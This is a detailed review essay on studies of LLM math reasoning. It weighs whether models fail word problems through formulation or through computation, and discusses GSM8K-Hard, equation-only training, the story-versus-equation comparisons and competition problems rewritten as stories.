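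Gao and colleagues made GSM8K-Hard because half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. They replaced one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The story and the required operations stay the same, so a lower score should mean worse arithmetic. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to about 23% with written steps, and from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs.

To check that arithmetic was the cause, they compared 25 pairs of written solutions to the original and altered problems and judged the reasoning to be identical in 16. At least one of these judgments looks wrong. In a problem about the price of contact lenses, Codex left out a 10% discount in the original version but applied it in the altered one.

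The larger numbers can also make a story absurd. One problem describes an amusement ride with 75 bumper cars and asks how many are yellow. The altered version keeps the total at 75 but changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738. The original reasoning then gives about −46.6 million yellow cars. Codex followed that reasoning but made an arithmetic error and answered −55,828,829.

The answer key also contains errors. Gao and colleagues produced most of it by putting the new numbers into programs that had solved the original problems. *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) reports that this procedure did not always update every number. The reference answer was wrong in 25 of the first 50 problems that the paper's own model seemed to get wrong. If that rate holds for the rest of the model's apparent errors, about 18% of all the reference answers are wrong.

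The scores from Sprague and colleagues suggest errors on a similar scale. The average score with the Python interpreter fell 21 points, from 81.3% on GSM8K to 60.1% on GSM8K-Hard. Because Python multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones, the drop must come from wrong reference answers or from the unusual numbers making the stories harder to formulate. The average score with written steps fell 45 points, and nearly half of that loss may also have nothing to do with arithmetic.

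The answer key also favors programs over written solutions, because it contains unrounded program output. If Courtney had reported an audience of 7,654,321, the expected answer would be about 6,378,600.83 people, and a model that sensibly rounded this to a whole number could be marked wrong. The model in *An Empirical Study* wrote programs, and scoring its unrounded results instead of rounded ones raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 63.3%.

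The interpreter's lead of about 20 points on GSM8K-Hard is therefore probably overstated, although it is hard to doubt that the interpreter does better. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the numbers in a more controlled way. It uses 100 GSM8K problems without division or fractions, raises the numbers through six levels of size, and excludes versions with negative results.

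### Models trained to use tools or reason at length

All four models in the experiment date from 2023 or 2024, and they handed over each plan once. Models trained to use tools can run some code, read the result and continue reasoning. *MARIO* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to alternate between text and code. The model scored 50.0% on GSM8K-Hard, while ToRA-Code, another tool-using model of the same size, scored 56.0%. *MARIO* attributes the model's low score partly to its rounding fractions of people and rejecting results such as negative ages, even after its code has computed the number in the answer key.

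Such a model's final answer no longer measures formulation alone, because the model may rewrite its plan after getting an absurd result or do some of the arithmetic in text. To measure its formulation in the same way, a researcher would have to save the first program it wrote, before it received any output, and score that program separately.

For models trained to reason at length, the question is still open. He and Wang introduce their study with such models' tendency to overthink, but they ran their experiments on GPT-4o and the older CodeLlama. GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement, since Llama 70B already reached 96.1% with ordinary written steps. A more informative test would have a new model write a plan and then answer directly from it. If GPT-5.5 can do five to seven operations without written reasoning, as Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest, it should turn its own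 grade-school plans into answers almost as well as Python does, and the large gap found in the 2024 models should nearly disappear.

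## Training a model to write only equations

In Sprague and colleagues' experiment, a plan did little to improve the model's direct answers because the model still had to do all of its arithmetic at once. In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amazon researchers Chung and Toshniwal (2026) let the model work in steps instead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K problems by writing a chain of short equations with no prose between them, then compared the model's own answers with those a program computed from the same equations.

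Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right equations, not doing the arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues concluded the opposite from the same problems, using models that included a Llama of the same size. Both can be right, because an equation such as 12/60 = 0.2 records an intermediate result that the model can read back. Chung and Toshniwal also conclude that a model learns equations badly when they contain only letters, but their evidence for this is more mixed.

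### One problem in three formats

Chung and Toshniwal illustrate their formats with the problem about Weng's pay:

| Format | Equations |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Letters | v0/v1 = v2, then v2 × v3 = v4 |
| Descriptive names | `hourly_rate` / `minutes_per_hour` = `rate_per_minute`, then `rate_per_minute` × `minutes_worked` = `total_earnings` |

The letter and name formats come with a list of values, such as v0 = 12 and v2 = 0.2.

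GSM8K's worked solutions mark most calculations with brackets, so a script could extract the equations for 84% of the training problems. A language model extracted most of the rest and made up the descriptive names. SymPy then checked that each chain led to the right answer, which left 7,310 training problems. Chung and Toshniwal fine-tuned Llama on each format with QLoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by training only a small set of added weights.

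Each solution gets two scores, one for the model's own answer and one for the answer a program computes from the model's equations. Suppose the model writes 12/60 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 50 = 12, then answers 12. Its answer is wrong, but the program computes 0.2 × 50 and gets 10, the right answer, so the formulation was correct. If the model writes 12 × 50 = 600, the solution is wrong on both scores.

### The two scores

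These are the results on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, the set of templates with changed names and numbers:

| Training | GSM8K: model's answer | GSM8K: program's answer | GSM-Symbolic: model's answer | GSM-Symbolic: program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary written steps) | 83.24% | – | 76.90% | – |
| Ordinary worked solutions | 76.95% | – | 72.70% | – |
| Number equations | 67.85% | 67.63% | 63.68% | 65.70% |
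| Letter equations | 52.46% | 58.91% | 46.66% | 57.84% |
| Equations with descriptive names | 66.41% | 60.50% | 62.54% | 64.00% |

With number equations, the model solved 895 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and the program solved 892. Using software for the arithmetic did not increase the number of problems solved, and the equations led to a wrong answer on nearly a third of the problems.

In Sprague and colleagues' experiment, the same model scored 61 points higher when Python ran its plan than when it answered directly from the plan. Software has less to correct when the model writes a chain of number equations, because the model works out 12/60, writes 0.2, and then has only 0.2 × 50 left to do. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied how information flows inside models as they write out multi-step arithmetic, and found that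 the models compute the answer iteratively as they write.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K-style problems. It solved 30.9% of the test problems when trained to give only the answer, and 61.6% when trained to write equations first. Writing steps also helps a model formulate the problem, so the gain may not come entirely from better computation.

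Chung and Toshniwal tested a model with written steps, and Cheng and colleagues had found that written steps remove most of the difficulty with arithmetic. The test therefore did not show that Cheng and colleagues were wrong about direct answering.

### Does the program match or beat the model?

Chung and Toshniwal base their conclusion on the observation that the program's accuracy "often matches or exceeds" the model's. On GSM8K, the program is clearly more accurate only for letters, by 6.5 points. The two are level for numbers, and the program is 5.9 points worse for descriptive names. On GSM-Symbolic, the program is more accurate in all three formats, by 2.0 points for numbers, 11.2 for letters and 1.5 for names.

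The claim is therefore a fair description, but "exceeds" is an odd argument for their verdict. If a program gets more right answers than the model from the same equations, the model must have lost those points in computation. Only equal scores would suggest that the model loses no points to arithmetic.

Wrong or unusable equations are a bigger problem than computation in every format, and the program's low scores are the better evidence for this. Even with letters, where the model loses most in computation, solving the equations with software raises the GSM8K score by 6.5 points, and 41% of the answers are still wrong.

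The near-perfect match for number equations may also be partly a result of how the program evaluates them. If the model writes 12/60 = 0.3 and then 0.3 × 50 = 15, a program that evaluates only the last equation will also get 15. To catch the error, the program has to correct 0.3 to 0.2 and use 0.2 in the second equation. This is easy when the equations use letters, because v2 links them. Chung and Toshniwal describe using this kind of substitution to check their training data, but they don't explain how the program links equations made of numbers.

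An older experiment that did carry corrections forward suggests that arithmetic errors have only a small effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that made written steps popular, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the equations in models' written solutions through a calculator and used each corrected result in the later equations. This raised GSM8K accuracy by only 1.7 to 3.5 points across five models.

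Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Calculation errors appeared in 42% of the solutions but were the only fault in just 8%, so most of those with bad arithmetic would have been wrong even if the arithmetic had been correct.

### Right answers from wrong equations

With descriptive names, the model answered 876 GSM8K problems correctly, while the program answered only 798 correctly. So on at least 78 problems, the model was right even though the program could not get the right answer from the model's equations.

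One of LaMDA's solutions shows how this can happen. A store hires 60 people to play elves, a third of them quit, and then 10 more quit. LaMDA wrote 60 − 1/3 = 40, then 40 − 10 = 30, and its final answer is correct. A program that computed 60 − 1/3 and then subtracted 10 from the result would get 59⅔ and then 49⅔. LaMDA had evidently subtracted a third of 60, so its first equation didn't match its calculation.

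Some chains may also fail because the model gives one quantity two names. If it writes `wallet_cost` in one equation and `cost_of_wallet` in the next, a program can't connect them, even though a reader would. Chung and Toshniwal don't report how many chains failed for this reason. Like Python programs that don't run, such failures would make the model's formulation look worse than it is.

The program's score can also err in the other direction. In a problem that Wei and colleagues discuss, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9 points. Prompted to write a single equation, LaMDA produced (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6 and answered 6. The equation wrongly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but its actual value is 9, so a program would score the formulation as correct.

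Gaur and Saunshi found a similarly loose connection between formulas and answers in GPT-3, even when the model could copy from its own numerical solution. The formula agreed with the numerical answer 83.9% of the time when that answer was right, but only 29.7% of the time when it was wrong. So in most of the cases where the answer was wrong, a reader could not have learned from the formula how GPT-3 made its mistake.

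### The cost of leaving out the prose

Chung and Toshniwal report that removing explanations lowers accuracy by 17 points. They compare training on number equations with the original model, whose accuracy they give as 84.5%, although their table lists it as 83.24%. More importantly, training on GSM8K's ordinary worked solutions, which include prose, already lowered the model's accuracy to 76.95%. The fair comparison is with the model trained on those solutions, and it shows that removing the prose lowers accuracy by about 9 points on both test sets.

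Smaller models have shown the opposite effect. Shen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 61.6% after training on equations alone and 54.1% after training on equations with explanations. In *Small Language Models are Equation Reasoners*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained four versions of T5, an older Google model, with 16 to 220 million parameters. All four did slightly better with equations, and the largest rose from 13% to 17%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the many ways of wording the same step confuse a small model.

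Llama 3.1 8B had already learned to reason in prose, so changing the format could hurt its performance more. Chung and Toshniwal also trained it on only 7,310 examples of the new format, while Shen and colleagues used 385,000. No one has tested whether more examples would close the performance gap.

An earlier result from Sprague and colleagues with the same Llama model weakens the conclusion about the bottleneck. Without extra training, the model's Python programs solved 80.3% of GSM8K problems, while the equation-trained versions solved between 58.9% and 67.6%. Llama can therefore formulate considerably more problems than the equation-trained scores suggest, and part of the shortfall that Chung and Toshniwal measured probably comes from the training itself.

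### Why letters hurt

The model's own answers on GSM8K scored 14 points lower when variables were named with letters instead of descriptive names. Chung and Toshniwal take this as evidence that meaningful names are crucial for learning the structure of equations. But the program's score is the one meant to measure structure, and its gap is only 1.6 points, or 21 problems, on GSM8K, though it is 6.2 points on GSM-Symbolic. Mismatched names may be hiding some of the benefit, but on these figures much of the advantage of descriptive names comes after the model has chosen its equations. Perhaps a name like `rate_per_minute`, unlike `v2`, helps the model keep track of which quantity to calculate.

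Equations written with numbers have the correct structure more often than equations written with letters, by about 8 or 9 points on both test sets, so letters seem to make formulation harder as well. But letters alone are evidently not much of an obstacle in short problems, since GPT-3 lost only about 5 points on Gaur and Saunshi's version of SVAMP, where the story contained the letters.

Chung and Toshniwal's format is more demanding. The story still contains the numbers 12 and 50, so the model has to assign the labels itself and remember which number each one stands for. Their labels, v0, v1 and v2, may also cause mistakes. Gaur and Saunshi avoided similar labels (x1, x2 and so on) because the model often mistook the number in the label for a coefficient.

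A model trained on this data also learns relations that hold only by coincidence, because equal numbers share a letter. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. The "half" and the "twice" both involve a 2, so the equations are v0/v1 = v2 and v3 × v1 = v4. If Betty had a third of the money instead, these equations would make her grandparents' gift three times her parents' gift. The version with names has the same fault, because it multiplies the parents' gift by a quantity called `divisor_two`.

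Replacing numbers with letters also removes clues. If a story mentions 12 cookies and 3 bags, the sizes suggest dividing 12 by 3, but x and y don't suggest an order. This may be why GPT-3's accuracy on division problems fell from 88.1% with numbers to 70.4% with letters. On multiplication, where order doesn't matter, accuracy rose from 68% to 90%, although the percentages imply that the sample had only ten multiplication problems. Chung and Toshniwal's stories keep this clue, so its loss can't explain their result.

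The most informative experiment on this point compares training models to write symbolic equations with and without accompanying words. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers in GSM8K stories with labels such as in0 and in1. They trained models to list the sub-questions, answer each in words and symbols, and leave the final calculation to SymPy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, reached 89.2% on the GSM8K test problems this way, close to the 91.8% it got with numbers and ordinary written steps. It got 70.7% when trained to write the symbolic equations without the words.

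Both versions used the same symbols, so the missing words account for the 18.5-point loss. Comments explaining single-letter names had similarly helped Codex in the *PAL* experiments. *AbstRaL* suggests that models have seen little multi-step reasoning in bare symbols during training, which is plausible but untested.

Two more variants show the effects of arithmetic and planning separately. When Qwen did every step itself, including the calculations SymPy had done, its accuracy was 88.9%, almost the same as with the tools. When the training solutions were still written in words but no longer listed the sub-questions or restated the relevant facts, accuracy on ordinary problems also barely changed, at 88.6%, but accuracy on problems with an added irrelevant detail fell from 82.3% to 66.8%.

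## Giving the model the equation instead of the story

Chung and Toshniwal used software to do the computation. The opposite experiment gives the model the correct equation, so it doesn't have to formulate the problem. In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) turned story problems into bare equations and tested 35 models on both versions.

The models did much worse on the stories, and Calais and colleagues concluded that small models struggle more with interpreting text than with solving equations. But a story requires both stages, so a lower score on stories doesn't by itself show that formulation is the weaker one. Calais and colleagues also used factor analysis, a statistical method, to argue that the two are distinct skills. That evidence is weak because the analysis may only have separated easy problems from hard ones.

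### From a subway ticket to an equation

Half the problems come from the mathematics section of ENEM, the Brazilian university entrance exam. In one problem, a subway sells blue and red tickets in booklets of nine. Two blue booklets and one red booklet cost R$32.40. The price of a blue ticket minus the price of a red one equals the price of a red one plus five cents. The solver must find the price of a red booklet.

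GPT-4 first wrote a SymPy program in which b is the price of a blue ticket and r the price of a red one. The cost of the three booklets becomes `2 * 9 * b + 9 * r - 32.40`, and the difference in price becomes `b - r - (r + 0.05)`. SymPy sets both expressions to zero and solves for b and r. The program then multiplies r by nine to get the price of a red booklet.

GPT-4 then turned the program into a question without a story: "Solve 9r from 18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05." The second equation gives b = 2r + 0.05, and substituting this into the first gives 45r + 0.90 = 32.40. A red ticket therefore costs R$0.70 and a booklet R$6.30. A model that starts from the equations still has to do algebra, but it doesn't have to work out how the prices are related or which one the question asks for.

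The researchers ran each program to check its answer, reviewed the results by hand, and deleted leftover phrases that explained what a variable stood for.

### Accuracy on the two versions

Calais and colleagues used 40 ENEM questions from 2016 to 2024, chosen at random from those without images or tables, and 40 problems from GSM8K. GPT-4 translated the ENEM questions into English. The models came from nine families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Gemini, and most had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each model received up to four prompts, which varied in whether they included two solved examples and whether they instructed the model to think step by step.

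| Problem set | Story | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| ENEM | 26.6% | 54.5% |

These averages over all models and prompts understate what some models can do. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, got only 3 or 4 of the 80 GSM8K items right without solved examples, but 64 or 65 with them. Two examples about trees and parked cars can't have taught it grade-school mathematics, so the low scores without them probably come from answers in the wrong format.

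The ENEM questions are also harder here than in the real exam, because Calais and colleagues removed the answer options to prevent guessing. Results from *MATH-PT* (2026), a collection of Portuguese-language olympiad and exam questions, show how much this may matter. On one level of its Brazilian questions, Qwen3-8B got 81% of the multiple-choice questions right and 53% of the open-ended ones, although the two sets probably differed in other ways too.

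### Where the "factor of 2 to 7" comes from

Calais and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy drops by a factor of 2 to 7 when models have to solve the full story. In their introduction they write instead that errors are 2 to 7 times higher for the story version of a typical question. These are different claims, and the averages don't support either range. Average accuracy was 1.4 times higher on equations than on stories for GSM8K, and 2.0 times higher for ENEM. The average error rate was 1.6 times higher on stories in both sets.

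The range does roughly fit the accuracies on single ENEM questions. Accuracy on the equations varied from about 30% to 80% across questions, while accuracy on most of the stories was between 10% and 20%. The medians were about 50% for the equations and 10% for the stories, a factor of five. For GSM8K they were about 80% and 50%, a factor of only 1.6.

The claim about errors can't be right for a typical ENEM question. If models fail on half their attempts at the equation, they can't fail more than twice as often on the story.

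### Which stage fails more often?

Under the conjunctive assumption, a model can never do better on stories than on their equations, even if it formulates well and calculates badly. Finding the bottleneck requires comparing accuracy on equations with accuracy on formulation, but Calais and colleagues didn't measure formulation.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how often the models formulated problems correctly. If they never solved a story when they couldn't solve its equation, then they solved 49% of the ENEM stories whose equations they could solve (26.6 ÷ 54.5), and 74% of those in GSM8K. They probably did no better at formulating the problems whose equations they couldn't solve, because those include more of the hard problems and more of the attempts by weak models.

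That puts formulation accuracy on ENEM at no more than about 49%, compared with 54.5% accuracy on the equations. Formulation was probably the bottleneck there, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that it causes most errors on competition problems rewritten as stories. On GSM8K, formulation accuracy was probably between 52% and 74%. Accuracy on the equations was 70.5%, which is within that range, so either stage could have been the bottleneck.

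Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in the study, had little trouble with either. It solved 76 of the 80 ENEM items with three of the four prompts, so it must have solved at least 36 of the 40 stories with each of those prompts.

### The mathematics in choosing an equation

Choosing an equation takes more than reading, though Calais and colleagues call the missing ability "text interpretation". In one ENEM question, each student in a school has a 30% chance of understanding English. An interviewer asks three students a question that any of them may answer, and the solver must find the probability that the interviewer gets an answer. The bare version is "Calculate 1 − (1 − 30/100)³." Someone who understands every word of the story may still not know that the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance of three failures.

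According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review of the field, education researchers usually divide this work into two steps. The student first builds a *situation model*, an understanding of what is happening in the story, and then translates it into a *mathematical model*. The equations in this experiment replace both steps. Calais and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete, giving the example of recognizing that the formula for the area of a circle applies.

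Some equations also include results that the model would otherwise have to calculate. In one GSM8K problem, a train travels 360 miles in 3 hours, and the solver must find how long another 240 miles would take. The equation version includes "rate = 120", the result of the first calculation. In another problem, three trucks carry 2,000 pounds each, and the equation already contains the total, 6,000. The models had less arithmetic to do with these equations than with the stories, so part of the accuracy gap between the two versions reflects computation. Accuracy on the equations would have been lower without these results, which makes it even harder to conclude that formulation was the bottleneck on GSM8K.

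### Every prompt allowed written steps

Cheng and colleagues also gave models the arithmetic without the story. They required the models to answer directly, and concluded that computation was the main obstacle. Calais and colleagues never required direct answers. Even their prompts without the step-by-step instruction asked for a "Solution" that ended with the final answer, and the two solved examples showed their working, such as 21 − 15 = 6.

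Models seem to have responded to these prompts differently. With no solved examples, the instruction to think step by step raised Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's score on the 80 ENEM items from 19 to 58, so the model had probably been answering directly without it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 63 to 56, which suggests it was already writing out steps without the instruction. The experiment therefore mostly shows how models perform when they can write out their work, and gives only a rough estimate of how much the writing helps.

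On ENEM, step-by-step prompts improved the equation scores more than the story scores. Calais and colleagues take this as evidence that stories require a level of reasoning that models typically can't reach even with written steps. A simpler explanation is that better computation helps with a story only if the model has formulated it correctly. If a model formulates half of the stories correctly, and written steps raise its accuracy on equations by 20 points without affecting formulation, the product rule predicts a gain of only 10 points on stories.

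### Two factors

Calais and colleagues then asked whether solving stories and solving equations are separate skills. For each combination of model and prompt, they recorded which of the 80 items in a set it got right. The items fall into two groups if the combinations that solve one equation tend to solve the others but don't do especially well on stories.

*Exploratory factor analysis* looks for such groups. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error term. With two factors:

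score on an item = L₁ × F₁ + L₂ × F₂ + error

F₁ and F₂ vary from model to model. The weights L₁ and L₂, called loadings, vary from item to item and measure how strongly the item depends on each factor. The software estimates all of these from the correlations between items. Its input doesn't identify which items are stories, and the researchers have to decide what the factors mean.

Calais and colleagues kept only the factors that explained more of the variance than factors from random data would, which left two in each problem set. Together, the two factors explained 38% of the variance on ENEM and 43% on GSM8K. The table shows which factor had the higher loading for each type of item, with the models' average accuracy in brackets.

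| Items | Mainly factor 1 | Mainly factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ENEM equations | 85% (accuracy 56%) | 15% (25%) |
| ENEM stories | 20% (40%) | 80% (21%) |
| GSM8K equations | 100% (76%) | none |
| GSM8K stories | 55% (70%) | 45% (39%) |

(The 76% for GSM8K equations doesn't match the 70.5% that Calais and colleagues report elsewhere, and they don't explain the difference.)

Calais and colleagues named factor 1 "equation resolution" and factor 2 "text interpretation". On ENEM, equations and stories separate fairly cleanly between the two factors. On GSM8K, more than half of the stories group with the equations, which they attribute to some stories being easy to translate into equations.

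### One skill or two?

The two factors are strongly correlated, at 0.71 on ENEM and 0.79 on GSM8K, so they share about 50% and 63% of their variance. A model that is good at one skill is therefore usually good at the other. The skills could still be separate, since reading and computation also overlap heavily in schoolchildren.

The bigger problem is that factor 2 may simply group the hard items. In every table row with items on both factors, accuracy is much lower for those on factor 2. The ENEM equations on factor 2 are also longer, averaging 13.7 terms compared with 7.3 for the others. The subway equations contain no story, yet they load more on the "text" factor (0.44) than on the "equation" factor (0.31). The easy story about the train loads at 0.88 on the "equation" factor and negatively on the "text" factor.

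Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1940s. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, describes a test in which people had to tell apart two tones of slightly different pitch. An analysis of the test produced three factors, and the psychologist J. P. Guilford accepted the hypothesis that they were three distinct abilities. Bond finds it more convincing that they were three levels of difficulty.

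Suppose there is only one skill, 80% of models solve an easy item, 20% solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two items is only 0.25, while two equally easy items that the same models solve have a correlation of 1. Easy items therefore cluster together, as do hard ones, and the analysis finds two factors even though there is only one skill.

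Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, recommended avoiding this by using the tetrachoric correlation instead of the ordinary one. It estimates how strongly the abilities behind two right-or-wrong items are related. Calais and colleagues don't state which correlation they used. If they used the ordinary one, difficulty alone could have produced their second factor.

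The ENEM analysis also has a less varied sample than its 123 combinations of model and prompt suggest. They come from only 34 models, most of which appear four times, and ten of the 34 are Qwen models or DeepSeek models built on Qwen. The comparison with random data normally assumes independent test-takers, so this repetition makes the factors look more certain than they are. Prompts can also create patterns of their own, as when Phi-4 failed almost everything until it saw two examples.

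Studies that compare whole benchmarks tend to find a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, including GSM8K. These percentages aren't comparable with the 38% and 43% above, because a benchmark total averages out the noise in single questions.

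A single factor may also reflect model size rather than a skill. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 mostly reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that such factors are largely stand-ins for model size. When Kearns assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead of a straight line, the same data gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 37%. The number of skills that a factor analysis finds depends partly on the researcher's assumptions.

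The clearest evidence that formulating and solving are separate skills would be some models that formulate well but solve equations badly, and others that do the reverse. Even with better statistics, this experiment couldn't identify the first kind. Such a model would do badly on both versions, because it could set up an equation from the story but not solve it. Identifying it would take a test of formulation alone, such as the letter formulas that Cheng and colleagues used.

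### Newer models

Larger models have since done well on ENEM. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave twenty models 4,515 questions from five Brazilian entrance exams. The best models got more than 94% right overall, though they did worse in mathematics. On the 2024 ENEM, even the weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below human test-takers only in mathematics.

In *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026), Nath, Graf and colleagues repeated the comparison of stories and equations on school algebra problems, using five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a third version that helps to separate reading from formulation. In one story, George rides a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, taking six hours in all. The equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. The third version puts this equation into words, with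 "some number" multiplied by the sum of 1 divided by 20 and 1 divided by 3. A model has to read this version, but it doesn't have to work out how distance, speed and time are related.

Nath and colleagues told the models to give only the final answer, although this doesn't rule out hidden reasoning. They report modest differences in average accuracy between the versions. But models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong, so similar averages don't mean that they solved the same problems in each version. If a model sometimes solved the story but failed the equation, that would violate the conjunctive assumption, as the results from Koedinger and Nathan's algebra students did.

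## Competition problems rewritten as stories

Cao and colleagues took competition problems that strong models can already solve and rewrote them as stories. To solve one, a model has to recover the original problem from the story. The leading models in the study reason at length before they answer, so the results don't measure direct answering.

Nearly every model did worse on the stories, and the drop in scores is convincing. Cao and colleagues attribute about 80% of the failures they examined to wrong formulation, but they examined only failures on problems whose original version the model had solved. Among all failures on the stories, the share due to wrong formulation could be closer to a third for one of the three models they examined.

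### One problem in three versions

Sixty of the problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Another 262 are the harder problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark ContextMATH in the full paper and CORE-MATH in the abstract published at ICLR 2026.

Each AIME problem has two story versions. These are the three forms of the last problem on one of the 2025 papers, slightly shortened:

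| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| Original | Count the ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none above 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Give the remainder when the count is divided by 1,000. |
| Plain story | Three components of an energy system have positive values of at most 729. The cubes of the values must add up to a multiple of 2,187. How many settings work (remainder after dividing by 1,000)? |
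| Story with hidden conditions | Three drones each fly a whole number of steps, below a threshold that is a power of 3. A drone may fly 250 steps but not 2,000. The cubes of the steps must add up to a multiple of some power of 3. A total of 8,748 works and 1,458 does not. How many flights work (remainder after dividing by 1,000)? |

The plain story gives both limits, 3⁶ (729) and 3⁷ (2,187). In the drone story, the solver has to deduce them. The threshold must be 729, because a threshold of 243 would rule out 250 steps and one of 2,187 would allow 2,000. The other number must be 2,187, the only power of 3 that divides 8,748 but not 1,458.

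The answer is 735, according to *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, a page on the mathematics teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh. The original problem allows values up to and including 729, but the drone story mistakenly requires values below 729, which changes the answer to 422. A model that followed the story's wording exactly would therefore be marked wrong.

OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the stories, and three reviewers with experience of competition mathematics checked and revised them. The reviewers also tried each story on Gemini and GPT-5 and looked for ambiguity whenever these models failed. They would have been less likely to notice ambiguity in a story that both models solved, so any remaining ambiguity probably lowers other models' scores more than those of Gemini and GPT-5.

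Hidden conditions make a problem harder in more than one way. For instance, instead of mentioning "25 indicator lights", a story might say that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs, so the solver must also work out the number of lights. The instructions to o1-mini also called for irrelevant details, such as a drone's wingspan.

Formulation is a smaller part of solving these problems than of solving grade-school ones. Once a solver has written 12 × (50/60) for Weng's pay, only arithmetic remains. A solver who has recovered the problem about triples from its story still has to find a way to count them, which is most of the difficulty. Cao and colleagues call everything after formulation "reasoning", a much broader category than "computation" in the earlier studies.

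### How far scores fell

The researchers tested 61 models. These are the AIME scores of four of the strongest:

| Model | 2024 original | 2024 plain story | 2024 hidden conditions | 2025 original | 2025 plain story | 2025 hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
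| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% | 67.9% | 57.1% | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |

Each set has only 30 problems, and every model except Qwen3-32B attempted each problem once, so GPT-5's drop on the plain stories of 2024 amounts to two problems. Qwen3-32B attempted each problem 16 times, so its scores are steadier. The researchers also wrote two more sets of plain stories for the 2024 problems. GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over the three sets, so an unlucky choice of stories doesn't explain its drop.

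Cao and colleagues report that plain stories lowered scores by an average of 13 points for both the 46 open models and the 15 they class as proprietary. For hidden conditions, they report drops of 34 points for the open models and 20 for the proprietary ones, but the 34 is too high. It appears to come from a baseline that includes the easier MATH-500 problems, which have no versions with hidden conditions. On the AIME problems alone, the open models lost about 22 points, nearly the same as the proprietary ones.

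They also write that further training in advanced reasoning doesn't improve performance on the stories. One of their two examples contradicts this. AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B improved on the model its developers started from, from 40.0% to 48.8% on the plain stories of 2024 and from 23.3% to 32.9% on those with hidden conditions. Its score on the original problems rose by much more, from 48.8% to 69.2%, so the gap between the original problems and the stories widened.

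### Formulation accuracy, necessity and sufficiency

To test formulation separately, the researchers asked 11 of the models to read each story and write out only the underlying mathematical problem. A judge model, again o1-mini, decided whether the result was equivalent to the original. Let F mean that the judge accepted the formulation, and R that the model gave the right answer when it solved the story. Cao and colleagues report three quantities:

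- Formulation accuracy, P(F), is the share of stories that the model formulates correctly.
- Necessity, P(F | R), is the share of correctly answered stories that the model also formulated correctly.
- Sufficiency, P(R | F), is the share of correctly formulated stories that the model also answered correctly.

If a model could never solve a story without formulating it correctly, and the test measured formulation perfectly, necessity would be 100%. GPT-5 averaged 81.4% for formulation accuracy, 85.6% for necessity and 82.7% for sufficiency. These figures determine how often the two successes coincide:

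P(F and R) = P(F) × P(R | F) = 0.814 × 0.827 ≈ 0.67

P(R) = P(F and R) / P(F | R) = 0.67 / 0.856 ≈ 0.79

GPT-5 got both the formulation and the answer right on about 67% of stories, and the answer right on about 79%. On 11.3% of stories (calculated from unrounded figures), it gave the right answer although the judge had rejected its formulation.

These are averages over five sets of stories, so the calculation is approximate. For the 120 AIME stories, the published percentages are precise enough to recover the actual counts:

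| GPT-5 on 120 AIME stories | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation accepted | 78 | 17 |
| Formulation rejected | 15 | 10 |

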